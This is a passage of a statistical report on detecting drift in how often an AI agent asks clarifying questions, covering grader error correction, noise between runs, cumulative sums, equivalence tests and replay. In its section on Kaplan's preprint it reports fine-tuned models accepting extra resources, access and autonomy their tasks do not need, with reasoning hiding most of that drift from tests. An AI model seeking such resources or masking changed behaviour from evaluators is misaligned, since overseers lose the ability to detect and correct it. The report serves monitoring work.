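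In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) use a grader's error rates to test whether a model meets a required standard. Suppose the company wants to show that its agent asks on at least 60% of ambiguous tasks. If the true rate were exactly 60%, the first grader would report 56%. With 200 replies labelled by people and 4,000 by the grader, allowing for chance errors in both sets raises the passing mark to about 59.4%. An agent with a reported rate of 64.5% would pass. The test has roughly a 5% risk of passing an agent that doesn't meet the standard. The allowance is larger when there are fewer human labels, so a company can't make the test easier to pass by checking the grader less.

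In most of Feng and colleagues' experiments, prediction-powered inference did better than their test. This method, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the human labels to measure the grader's average error without separating missed questions from false ones. In its simplest form,

estimated rate = grader's rate on the large set + (people's rate − grader's rate) on the small set.

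If people find that the agent asked in 70% of the small set and the grader's rate on the same set is 64.5%, the company adds 5.5 points to the grader's rate on the large set. A refined version gives less weight to the grader's labels when they are poor, so a bad grader harms the estimate less than it does under the Rogan–Gladen correction.

With the Rogan–Gladen formula, the company can reuse error rates measured in week 1 even if the true ask rate changes. Suppose the true rate falls to 58% in week 6 while the grader's error rates stay the same, so the grader records 54.3%. The formula still gives 58%, but adding the 5.5-point correction from week 1 gives 59.8%. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction for this reason, though it relies on the grader making the same kinds of mistake each week. Prediction-powered inference does not, provided people label a fresh random sample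 every week.

### When the grader's error rates change

A grader can become less accurate even if nobody changes it. Suppose it detects 95% of questions in chats but only 70% of those inside an agent's long progress reports. If 80% of the agent's questions come in chats, the grader's overall sensitivity is 90%. If that share falls to 40%, its sensitivity falls to 80%. The measured ask rate would then drop by seven points, the same as if the company had switched graders. If the company still corrected with the old sensitivity, it would calculate an ask rate of 61.8% when the true rate was still 70%.

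*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a language model's accuracy as a grader can depend on whose answers it grades. Fiedler had language models grade answers from two other models and scored each grader as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, so that a perfect grader scores 1 and a guessing one scores 0. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when grading answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 when grading answers from Gemma 3. When Fiedler used one set of error rates to correct the results for both models, one comparison ranked the worse model higher with high confidence.

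The correction divides by this score, so it magnifies any mismatch when the grader is weak. The company's graders score 0.85 and 0.75, which is high enough that this is not a serious problem. But the replies from week 1 and week 6 may not be equally hard to grade, particularly if the agent has started to phrase its questions differently. The company should measure the error rates again in week 6 before it trusts a comparison between the two weeks.

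Measuring the error rates separately for chats and progress reports would also solve the problem, although each estimate would then rest on fewer labels. To get more from small samples, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating the model's failure rate and the grader's error rates together, while keeping the error rates within a range that is plausible given the human labels. Grouping the replies by the grader's confidence and estimating each group separately reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best rival method, with the largest gains when there were few human labels. Limiting the error rates to a range lowers the variance but introduces some bias if the range is wrong.

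### Measuring without reading private conversations

Anthropic's users may not want its staff to read their work. Anthropic used a privacy-preserving tool in which Claude classified each interaction, and researchers could not manually inspect the underlying data. The tool discarded groups of similar tasks that came from too few customers.

Both protections make measurement harder. The results could omit a type of ambiguity that only a few customers run into, even if the agent handles it badly. And if nobody can read the conversations, nobody can directly measure the grader's errors on them. Anthropic checked Claude's classifications against internal data where it could. Claude was nearly always right when it classified a tool call as having no human involvement, but it sometimes labelled calls as having human involvement when they had none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human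 involvement as upper bounds.

The company could run its detector and grader where the conversations are stored, and export only the number of tasks and questions of each type. It could then ask some users for permission to have people read their tasks, and use those tasks to estimate the error rates. The grader might still make different mistakes on other users' tasks. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* has a similar gap. It applies error rates from 164 checked pairs of review comments to 65,704 pairs, but none of the checked pairs compares two human reviewers, and the paper acknowledges that it has not tested whether the rates carry over.

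Comparing the grader's readings for the two groups of users helps only a little. A reading of 64.5% in both groups could come from different true rates, such as 70% in one, where the grader's sensitivity is 90%, and 79% in the other, where it is 80%. Privacy rules may also require the company to delete most transcripts, which would prevent it from relabelling them later. It could keep transcripts from users who consent and only the labels for the rest.

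### What Anthropic found in Claude Code

Anthropic's study contains the main published data on how often an agent asks questions in real use. It covers late 2025 and early 2026 and includes an analysis of 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by the complexity of the user's goal. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted Claude more on complex tasks, but the rate of questions rose faster than the rate of interruptions.

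Cosmic's *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), a software company's blog post, reports second-hand that on the most complex tasks Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1%. Neither figure appears in Anthropic's text, so Cosmic probably took them from the chart. They fit Anthropic's description but are best treated as approximate.

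Anthropic also had Claude classify the reasons why it stopped and why users interrupted it. These were the most common:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| It offered a choice between approaches | 35% | They added technical details or corrected a mistake | 32% |
| It needed test results or other diagnostics | 21% | Claude was stuck, too slow or doing too much | 17% |
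| The request was vague or incomplete | 13% | They could now carry on without help | 7% |
| It lacked a password or other access | 12% | They preferred to do the next step, such as testing, themselves | 7% |
| It wanted approval before acting | 11% | Their requirements had changed | 5% |

Only 13% of the stops clearly match this report's definition of deferring on ambiguity. Stopping to offer a choice between approaches might count if the user's wording allowed both, but not if Claude was just offering technical alternatives. The share of stops that counted could therefore range from 13% to 48%, depending on how a grader treated these choices. The 32% of interruptions in which users supplied context or corrections may include cases where Claude should have asked first, but not cases where nobody was watching to interrupt.

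None of this shows whether Claude asked at the right times. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 turns are ambiguous and an agent asks questions in 164 turns, or 16.4%. Those 164 turns could be 156 ambiguous ones and 8 clear ones, which would be excellent, or 33 ambiguous ones and 131 clear ones, which is about what asking at random would produce.

The increase with complexity has the same limitation. Complex tasks probably contain more ambiguity, so an agent that could recognise it would ask more often. The company's agent would ask on 11.5% of all tasks if a tenth were ambiguous and on 18% if a fifth were, even if its ability to recognise ambiguity stayed the same. Anthropic sees the increase as a sign that Claude has some awareness of its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude prepares a plan before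 it acts, may also affect the figures.

### How users change the sample

Users adjust to an agent as they get to know it. In Anthropic's data, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that they had moved from approving every action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

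Some of this may be a difference between people, because only the heaviest users reach 750 sessions. Claude Code also asks for approval by default, so users who want it to act more independently have to change the setting, which they may take a while to do. Whatever the reason for the difference, a change in the mix of new and experienced users can change the averages. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026. If a product's existing users interrupt in 9% of turns and an equal number of new users interrupt in 5%, the average falls to 7% even though no user has changed how often they interrupt.

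Deferral rates can shift in the same way. When users learn to supply dates and file names, the ambiguous tasks that remain are harder on average. Such tasks also become rarer, which lowers the recorded rate further unless someone removes the detector's false alarms.

Other users might turn the questions off, either through a setting that stops the agent from asking or by writing "don't ask, just do it" in their standing instructions. If these users account for 17% of ambiguous tasks and the agent asks on 70% of the others, the overall ask rate is 58%, which is the running example's figure for week 6. Approving actions automatically is a separate choice from turning off questions. The AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* page notes that in this mode the agent can take many steps without approval but still asks for clarification when it needs to.

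The company should report separately on tasks where the user has turned questions off. A user who says "use your judgement" has left the choice of font to the agent, so the agent is right not to ask about it. The same instruction may not cover deleting customers who have no backup record. If the company left these tasks out, it would also miss the users the agent had annoyed most, since people who get many needless questions have the most reason to turn them off.

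Some annoyed users will stop using the agent, and their tasks will disappear from the sample without any change of settings. To detect this, the company can follow everyone who was active in week 1 and record how many are still active in week 6, how many have switched questions off, and how often the agent asks the rest. It can report users who joined later separately. If the overall ask rate has fallen but the rate is steady among users who stayed and kept questions on, a change in who uses the agent, and how, becomes a more likely explanation for the fall.

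## Deciding whether a difference is real

If the company measured the ask rate twice in one week, on two random samples of tasks, it would probably get two different figures. The samples would contain different tasks, and the agent might ask about a given task in one run and guess in another. Before the company concludes anything from a fall from 70% to 58%, it has to know how much the recorded rate varies when nothing has changed.

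### How much an unchanged model varies

A language model usually picks each token at random from the likely candidates, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks the less likely ones. At temperature 0 it always takes the most likely token, so its replies should be identical every time. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks, using three models, two harnesses and two temperatures. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination of model, harness and temperature. Temperature 0 did not reduce the spread, because rounding errors and the way servers group requests still cause small differences in the computation. Two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies.

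Variation of this size can easily mislead someone who runs a test only a few times. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six combinations of agent and model 52 times. The typical standard deviation between identical runs (0.0107 on their accuracy measure) was larger than the gap between the best and worst combinations' averages (0.0095). When they compared two combinations on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They studied only one task, but *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that run-to-run noise made up about 54% of the variance in scores on other tasks.

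The noise is concentrated in borderline tasks. In *AgentLens* (2026), one model attempted 32 test scenarios five times each. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. Asking should follow the same pattern. If a(x), the probability that the agent asks on task x, is 0% or 100%, the agent does the same thing on every run, and its behaviour varies most when a(x) is near 50%.

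Refusing a request is more like asking than coding is, because refusing and asking are both yes-or-no decisions that developers train into a model. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and found that, depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts drew a refusal in some runs and compliance in others. Among runs at the same temperature, the average rate of such flips rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1.

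Ambiguity may add to the noise. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, had agents carry out desktop computer tasks three times each. They then rewrote the instructions to clarify what counted as success and ran the tasks again.

| Model | Success in a single run, original | Clarified | Success in all three runs, original | Clarified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
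| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 68.1% | 45.4% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 73.1% | 61.2% | 67.3% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 55.5% | 35.7% | 38.2% |

Part of the improvement came from easier tasks, because the rewritten instructions drew on the program that checked the results. But for GPT-5 and Claude, success in all three runs rose more than success in a single run, which suggests that they also became more consistent. Kimi did not show this pattern. If ambiguous instructions make agents less predictable, the ask rate is particularly noisy, because the company calculates it only from ambiguous tasks.

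Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, calls variation between identical runs "baseline behavioural drift", but it is better to distinguish this variation from drift. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, treat each reply as one draw from a distribution, which they estimate by running the same prompt many times. If an agent asks on a task in seven runs out of ten, its a(x) is 70%. It has drifted if a(x) falls to 50%, but not if it guesses in a single run.

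### The smallest change that 400 tasks can reveal

Suppose that the company labels 400 ambiguous tasks each week. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, which is the usual starting point for error bars on tests of language models, treats the tasks as a random sample from a larger population. If they are independent, a rate r measured on n tasks has a standard error of

√[r × (1 − r) / n].

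For a rate of 70% on 400 tasks, the standard error is 2.3 percentage points. It reflects random variation in which tasks arrive and in how the agent responds to each. With a test suite, the company can reduce the second source of variation by running every task several times, an approach that Miller and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) both discuss, but in production the agent normally handles each task only once.

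The difference between two weeks has a standard error of √(2.3² + 2.3²), or 3.2 points. By the usual convention, a difference is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens in 5% of comparisons when nothing has changed. But if the true change were exactly 1.96 standard errors, chance would push the measured difference below that line about half the time. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true change has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

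minimum detectable change = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × 3.24 = 9.1 points.

So the company can reliably detect a difference between two weeks only if it is at least about 9 points. To detect a difference half that size, it would need four times as many tasks, or 1,600 a week. The same rule applies to benchmarks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka report that, in the power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues, detecting a two-point gain takes about nine runs and detecting a one-point gain takes 36.

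These calculations assume that the 400 tasks are independent, but one user's tasks tend to be alike. If 100 users supply four tasks each, and the agent's responses to any two tasks from the same user have a correlation of 0.2, the variance grows by a factor known as the design effect:

1 + (4 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.6.

The standard error grows by a factor of √1.6, or about 1.26, and the minimum detectable change becomes 11.5 points. The 400 tasks provide only as much information as 250 independent ones. Miller found a much larger effect on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, where allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error. The software library *evalci* (2026) makes this adjustment automatically.

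The fall from 70% in week 1 to 58% in week 6 passes this stricter test. Its standard error is 4.3 points after accounting for the grouping, so the 95% interval for the true fall runs from about 4 to 20 points. The company can be fairly confident that the rate fell, but has only a rough idea of how far.

Rates for each type of ambiguity are harder to compare because each uses only some of the 400 tasks. The table assumes that the tasks are independent and that their mix is the same as in week 1.

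| Type of ambiguity | Tasks a week | Ask rate in week 1 | Smallest fall with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 120 | 90% | 13 points |
| Several readings | 200 | 70% | 13 points |
| Contradictory instructions | 80 | 40% | 20 points |

With two weeks of data, the company could reliably detect a drop in the ask rate on contradictory instructions only if the rate fell by at least half. Over-asking is easier to monitor. If 3,600 clear tasks arrive alongside 400 ambiguous ones and the agent asks on 5% of the clear tasks, the company could detect a rise of about 1.5 percentage points.

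Even clustered standard errors can be too small, because they usually leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of grading model and the wording of its instructions (Messing, 2026, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*). In tests on safety and political ideology, the ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. Labelling more tasks makes the shortfall worse. Suppose the choice of grader typically shifts the company's recorded rate by two points either way. With 40,000 tasks, the ordinary formula would give a standard error of 0.2 points, but the real uncertainty would still be about two points. Much of this error cancels when the same grader labels both weeks, if its error rates stay the same.

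### Kaplan's calibrated instrument

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, an October 2026 preprint by Jerry Kaplan of Stanford, checks tests of a model's behaviour the way a technician checks a laboratory scale, by measuring the same object twice and then trying known weights. Kaplan wanted to know whether fine-tuning a model on one subject changes how it behaves on others. His main set of 30 questions, each in six wordings, covers self-interest, meaning whether a model turns down extra resources, access or autonomy that its task does not require. Another language model, the classifier, labels each reply, and the result is the share of replies in which the tested model declined. Kaplan tested Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase.

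In a null test, forty versions of the models answered every question twice. Nothing changed between the two rounds, so any difference was noise. The rounds typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the 5% expected by chance. The company could run a similar check by randomly splitting one week's users into two groups and comparing their ask rates. If repeated splits gave a significant difference much more often than one time in twenty, the company's standard errors would be too small.

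To create drift of known strength, Kaplan fine-tuned the models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share with subtly harmful answers from 0% to 100%. He compared each version with the one trained only on correct answers, which separated the effect of the harmful content from that of fine-tuning in general. The company could run a similar test by taking a sample of the agent's replies and replacing a tenth of them with replies that never ask. If the agent's true rate of asking is 70%, the rate should fall to 63%, and the company can check whether its method detects the drop.

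Kaplan had the classifier label the same replies twice to see how much of the variation it caused. The classifier accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variation, while the models' own randomness accounted for 73% to 96%, so more questions would improve precision far more than a better classifier would. In Messing's safety test, however, differences between graders were the largest source of error. The results are compatible because Messing compared several graders, while Kaplan used the same one throughout and looked only at changes.

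Kaplan reports a minimum detectable change for each comparison, set at 2.8 standard errors. On self-interest, this was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, where results varied little because the model declined the extra resources about 95% of the time. It was 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama. On a separate set of 35 harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points.

**Bounds on "no change".** When a comparison finds no drift, Kaplan gives an equivalence bound, the smallest symmetric range around zero that contains the whole 90% interval. If the interval runs from −2.9 to +0.9 points, the bound is 2.9 points, and a larger change in either direction is unlikely.

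The table shows the percentage-point difference between the share of self-interested offers that the models declined and the share declined by the version trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of the training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
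| Llama | Not tested | Not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

After training on 75% harmful data, Qwen seemed almost unchanged when it reasoned first, with a drift of 1.2 points and an equivalence bound of 2.9. With reasoning off, the same weights drifted by 30.4 points. The model's internal activity, measured before any reasoning, had also shifted substantially, by 71% as much as after training on fully harmful data. In a separate experiment with the same share of harmful data, just 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the drift, reducing it from 21 points to 5.

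Kaplan offers several possible explanations. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also bring back the effects of the original safety training. Finally, every version declined more often when it reasoned, which left less room at the top of the scale for differences between versions, although this alone could not hide a 30-point gap.

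The study is a single-author preprint on two small open models. Kaplan caused the drift deliberately and measured it with chat questions, none of which tested whether a model asks about ambiguity. Readings from the unmodified Qwen varied by up to about 3 points between server instances, and the comparisons with reasoning on did not all use the same instance. The bound of 2.9 points is therefore too narrow, though a 3-point error is small compared with the 30-point difference between reasoning on and off.

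If the same thing can happen with asking, the company should run its test suite at every reasoning setting its users might have. A suite run with full reasoning could miss a fault that appears when an operator shortens the reasoning to save money. Kaplan's preliminary run also supports tracking separate rates. Across seven kinds of behaviour, the combined score changed by 2.6 points, within the noise, while the self-interest score fell by about 18.

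### A decline too slow to see from week to week

Suppose the company's agent had ask rates of 70%, 69%, 66%, 64%, 61% and 58% in its first six weeks. The rate never fell by more than three points from one week to the next, and a difference between two weeks has to exceed about 6.5 points to be significant, even if the tasks are independent. A company that compared each week only with the one before would report "no significant change" five times while the rate fell by twelve points.

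A cumulative sum avoids this by adding up small shortfalls from a fixed baseline. The British statistician E. S. Page introduced the method in 1954 for industrial quality control. With r(t) as the rate in week t and 70% as the baseline, the company updates the sum each week as follows:

C(t) = the larger of 0 and C(t − 1) + [70 − r(t)] − 2.5.

The 2.5 points are an allowance for noise. The allowance is usually half the fall that the company wants to catch quickly, and here that fall is five points. If the rate stays near 70%, the allowance keeps pulling the sum back to zero. The company raises an alarm when the sum passes 10.

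| Week | Ask rate | Fall since the previous week | Shortfall from 70% | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 69% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 66% | 3 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 64% | 2 | 6 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 61% | 3 | 9 | 11.5 (alarm) |
| 6 | 58% | 3 | 12 | 21.0 |

The baseline has to stay fixed. If the company replaced it each week with the previous week's rate, the sum would never rise above 1, because the allowance would absorb nearly all of each fall.

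The allowance and the threshold determine how often false alarms occur and how quickly the company detects a real fall. With 400 tasks a week and the grouping by user described above, an agent whose true rate stayed at 70% would cause a false alarm about once in 1,900 weeks. If the true rate suddenly dropped by five points, the alarm would come after about five weeks on average. A single comparison between two weeks would detect that drop less than a third of the time.

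The false-alarm figure depends on an accurate baseline. If the true rate was always 67% and the company recorded 70% in week 1 by chance, the average shortfall of three points would exceed the allowance. The sum would tend to rise and set off a false alarm within three or four months on average. The company could reduce this risk by labelling more of the first week's traffic. With 2,000 independent ambiguous tasks instead of 400, the baseline's standard error would fall from 2.3 points to 1.

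### Looking every week without too many false alarms

The more often the company checks, the more likely it is to get a significant result by chance. If it tests each week's rate against a known baseline at the 5% level, an unchanged agent has a 1 − 0.95²⁶, or 74%, chance of triggering at least one false alarm in half a year. Testing each type of ambiguity separately raises that chance further.

One remedy is to divide the 5% among all the planned tests. With 26 of them, a difference would have to be 3.1 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96, and the minimum detectable change between two weeks would rise from about 9 to 13 points. The company would also have to decide in advance how many tests to run, which is awkward when it expects to monitor the agent for as long as people use it.

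A *confidence sequence* does not need a fixed number of tests. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one moment chosen in advance. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals with a 95% chance that every one of them contains the true value at its time, however long the series runs. The company can therefore look every week and stop as soon as an interval excludes the baseline, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins introduced the idea in 1967. In a common version for large samples, the interval extends on each side of the average by

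standard error × √[2 × (1 + 1/v) × ln(√(1 + v) / 0.05)],

where v grows in proportion to the number of tasks so far. Setting v = n/300 makes the intervals most efficient at around 2,400 tasks, which the company reaches in week 6. At that point they extend 3.0 standard errors each way, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary interval.

In the example, the average rate over the first four weeks is 67.25%. An ordinary interval would run from 64.9% to 69.6%, which excludes the 70% baseline, but the company could not trust it after checking the results every week. The confidence sequence runs from 63.7% to 70.8%, which still includes 70%. By week 5 the average is 66%, and the confidence sequence excludes 70%, running from 62.8% to 69.2%. If the tasks are grouped by user as before, the intervals are wider and do not exclude 70% until week 6.

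A confidence sequence tracks the average since release, so it responds slowly to a late change. If the rate stayed at 70% for 40 weeks and then dropped to 58%, the confidence sequence would typically take five more weeks to exclude 70%, whereas a cumulative sum would pass its threshold in two. The cumulative sum is better for the weekly alarm, and the confidence sequence is more useful when the company wants to state a range for the average that stays valid however often it checks the data.

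### Why "no significant change" does not show persistence

The ask rate fell by one point between weeks 1 and 2, which is far from significant. But the 90% interval, accounting for the grouping by user, runs from a fall of 7.8 points to a rise of 5.8. The data are therefore consistent both with no change in the agent and with a loss of more than a tenth of its tendency to ask.

A company that treats a non-significant result as proof that the behaviour has held up benefits from collecting less data. With only 50 ambiguous tasks a week, it would miss the full twelve-point fall about three times in four. An equivalence test removes this advantage by requiring evidence that any change is small. The company sets a margin in advance, such as five points, and concludes that the rate has held only if the whole 90% interval for the change lies between −5 and +5. It uses a 90% interval because it is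 running two tests, each at the 5% level, one to rule out a fall of more than five points and the other to rule out a rise of more than five.

The margin should depend on how much harm the extra guesses do. With 400 ambiguous tasks a week, a five-point fall in the deferral rate means 20 more guesses. If a tenth of them are wrong and each mistake takes five hours to repair, users lose ten hours a week. The company might accept that for a large workforce, but it would want a much smaller margin for requests to delete records that have no backup.

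Showing equivalence takes more data than detecting a large change. If an agent's ask rate stays at 70%, the company would need about 1,440 independent ambiguous tasks in each period to have an 80% chance of showing that the rate changed by less than five points. Allowing for the grouping of tasks by user raises that to about 2,300, which would take nearly six weeks per period to collect at 400 a week. If the company is concerned only about falls, it can drop the test for a rise and would then need about 1,660 tasks per period, again allowing for grouping.

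With enough data, a change can be statistically significant and still be within the margin. If the company had 20,000 independent ambiguous tasks in each period, a drop of 1.5 points would be significant, with a 90% interval of roughly 0.7 to 2.3 points. The agent would have changed, but by less than the company had decided to worry about.

The overall rate can stay steady while the rates for each type of task fall, so the company would have to test each type separately, and the rare ones take a long time. At 80 contradictory instructions a week, it would need about 20 weeks of traffic on each side of the comparison to establish that the 40% rate had held to within five points, or about five weeks for a margin of ten points. A replay can give a more precise answer from fewer tasks.

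## Finding out what changed

By week 6, the company can be confident that its ask rate has fallen from 70%, but it does not know why. It should check four things in this order:

1. The measurement, meaning the grader and the method for finding ambiguous tasks.
2. The inputs, meaning the tasks users send and the form in which they reach the agent.
3. The system's settings in a broad sense, including the system prompt, the tools, the memory, the amount of reasoning, and the software and hardware that run the model.
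4. The weights.

The early checks take little effort, and the later ones depend on them. For example, comparing two task mixes is of little use if the labels have changed. The weights come last because a change in the settings can look like a change in the weights, and because a company that rents its model usually cannot inspect the weights.

### Checking the measurement

The company can use its current grader to relabel the 400 replies the company stored in week 1. If the grader again labels 280 of them as questions, it has not become stricter about replies of that kind. The company should also measure the grader's error rates again on a sample from week 6, as described earlier.

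*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) shows how much the scoring method can matter. One of its tests compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on 50 easy programming problems. The researchers sent each reply unedited to an online judge, and the share that passed fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version had put formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running. After the researchers removed the extra text, the June version passed 70%, so its code had improved. The added formatting was still a fault, because the prompt had asked for code only.

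A broken measurement can also hide a fall in the ask rate. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) uses its title term for cases where a system fails while every measurement of it looks normal. In a collection of 36 public incidents, 53% were silent in this way. That figure partly reflects the definitions, because one of the six classes of failure is failure of the measurement itself, which automatically counts as silent. Still, relabelling old replies from time to time is worthwhile even when the ask rate is steady.

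### Splitting the fall between mix and response

Suppose the measurement is sound. The company next compares the task mix and the separate ask rates for the two weeks.

| Type of ambiguity | Share, week 1 | Share, week 6 | Ask rate, week 1 | Ask rate, week 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 30% | 20% | 90% | 85% |
| Several readings | 50% | 45% | 70% | 60% |
| Contradictory instructions | 20% | 35% | 40% | 40% |
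| **Overall ask rate** | | | **70%** | **58%** |

Both the mix and the rates have changed. To see how much each contributed, the company can change one and then the other. With the week-6 mix and the week-1 rates, the overall rate would be 0.20 × 90 + 0.45 × 70 + 0.35 × 40 = 63.5%, so changing the mix first attributes 6.5 points of the fall to the mix and 5.5 to the agent's response. The overall rate is also 63.5% with the week-1 mix and the week-6 rates, so changing the rates first attributes 6.5 points to the agent's response and 5.5 to the mix.

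The order matters because the rates fell only on missing information and several readings, which made up 80% of the ambiguous tasks in week 1 but 65% in week 6. Averaging the two orders gives 6 points each:

mix part = Σ (change in share) × (average of the two rates)

response part = Σ (average of the two shares) × (change in rate)

The average is a fair summary, but the company may need the figure from one particular order. For example, it would regain 5.5 points by restoring the old rates today, because those rates would apply to today's mix.

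The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published this method in 1955 for comparing rates between populations. The economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder later developed a version based on regression, which can include characteristics that vary continuously, such as session length. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, show that the two methods give the same results only in special circumstances, so the company should say which it used.

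Neither version can compare rates on a type of task that appears in only one of the weeks. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, deal with this by making the comparison on a shared distribution, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both datasets. If p(x) and q(x) are the shares of an input in the two datasets, its weight in the shared distribution is proportional to

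p(x) × q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)].

The change in performance then has three parts: moving from the first dataset's inputs to the shared ones, changing how outcomes relate to the shared inputs, and moving from the shared inputs to the second dataset's. For example, a model trained to predict employment in West Virginia was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. Cai and colleagues attributed about 6.3 points of the drop to differences in how people's characteristics related to their employment, and about 2 points to differences in who lived in each state.

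For the company's figures, the three parts are 2.9 points for the mix, 6.1 for the response and another 2.9 for the mix, which is close to the simple average. The method is more useful when new types of task appear, because its last part then includes tasks that were rare or absent in week 1. However, Cai and colleagues warn that the division between the two mix parts can be arbitrary. The method does not work if the two weeks have no types of task in common.

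**Limits of the split.** The response part may reflect a change in the tasks rather than drift in the agent. Suppose a sixth of the week-6 tasks with several readings look precise, like the price-list request, and the agent asks on only 10% of those and 70% of the rest. Its overall rate on tasks with several readings would fall from 70% to 60% even though the agent had not changed. The same problem arises in social research. *Decomposing mental health inequities*, a study of ethnic and gender differences in the UK, notes that the part of a gap not explained by recorded characteristics also includes the contribution of unobserved factors.

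The company's own software can also alter the inputs. If the program that loads attachments starts to drop the second of two price lists, the agent sees no conflict and has nothing to ask about. That program is part of the system, so this is drift, although at first it looks like a change in the tasks. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) separates changes in the population from faults in the data pipeline by reproducing both on older data with known answers. In tests with simulated faults, this generally improved estimates of a model's performance and of how much a repair would help.

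The split is also imprecise. With 400 independent tasks in each week, the mix part has a standard error of about 1.3 points and the response part about 3.2. A response part of 6 points is therefore just short of statistical significance.

### Replaying the same tasks

A replay gives a more precise answer because it holds the tasks fixed. The company runs the 400 stored tasks from week 1 on the current system. The agent asked on 280 of them (70%) in week 1 and asks on 254 (63.5%) now.

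| | Asks now | Does not ask now | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Asked in week 1** | 234 | 46 | 280 |
| **Did not ask in week 1** | 20 | 100 | 120 |
| **Total** | 254 | 146 | 400 |

The agent's behaviour changed on 66 tasks. If its tendency to ask had stayed the same, chance would have produced about as many gains as losses. The paired test, known as McNemar's test, compares the two:

z = (46 − 20) / √(46 + 20) = 3.2.

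This is well above the 1.96 needed for significance. A test that treated the two rates as coming from separate samples would give about 1.95, which is borderline. Pairing the tasks helps because each one is equally hard to recognise as ambiguous in both runs. If tasks from the same user inflate the variance as much as in the earlier example, z falls to about 2.5, which is still significant.

The company has to replay all 400 tasks, including the 120 on which the agent did not ask. Suppose an unchanged agent, by chance, doesn't ask on 20 tasks where it had asked before, and asks on 20 where it hadn't. A replay of only the 280 tasks on which it had asked would include the first 20 changes but not the second, so the agent would seem to ask 7% fewer questions.

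The net change can also be much smaller than the number of changed answers. Chen and colleagues found that 12.2% of GPT-4's answers to questions from a US medical licensing exam differed between the March and June versions, while its accuracy fell by only about four percentage points. The June version corrected some errors and made new ones. For the company, 20 gained questions do not make up for 46 lost ones if the lost ones concerned deleting records, so someone should read both groups.

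If the company has kept the complete week-1 system, it can also run that system on the week-6 tasks. This gives four rates:

| | Week-1 tasks | Week-6 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **Week-1 system** | 70% | 63.5% |
| **Week-6 system** | 63.5% | 58% |

Comparing the rows shows the effect of the system, and comparing the columns shows the effect of the tasks. The result agrees with the earlier split but does not depend on how anyone labelled the types. If precise-looking requests had caused the whole fall in the separate rates, the two systems would have asked equally often on the week-6 tasks.

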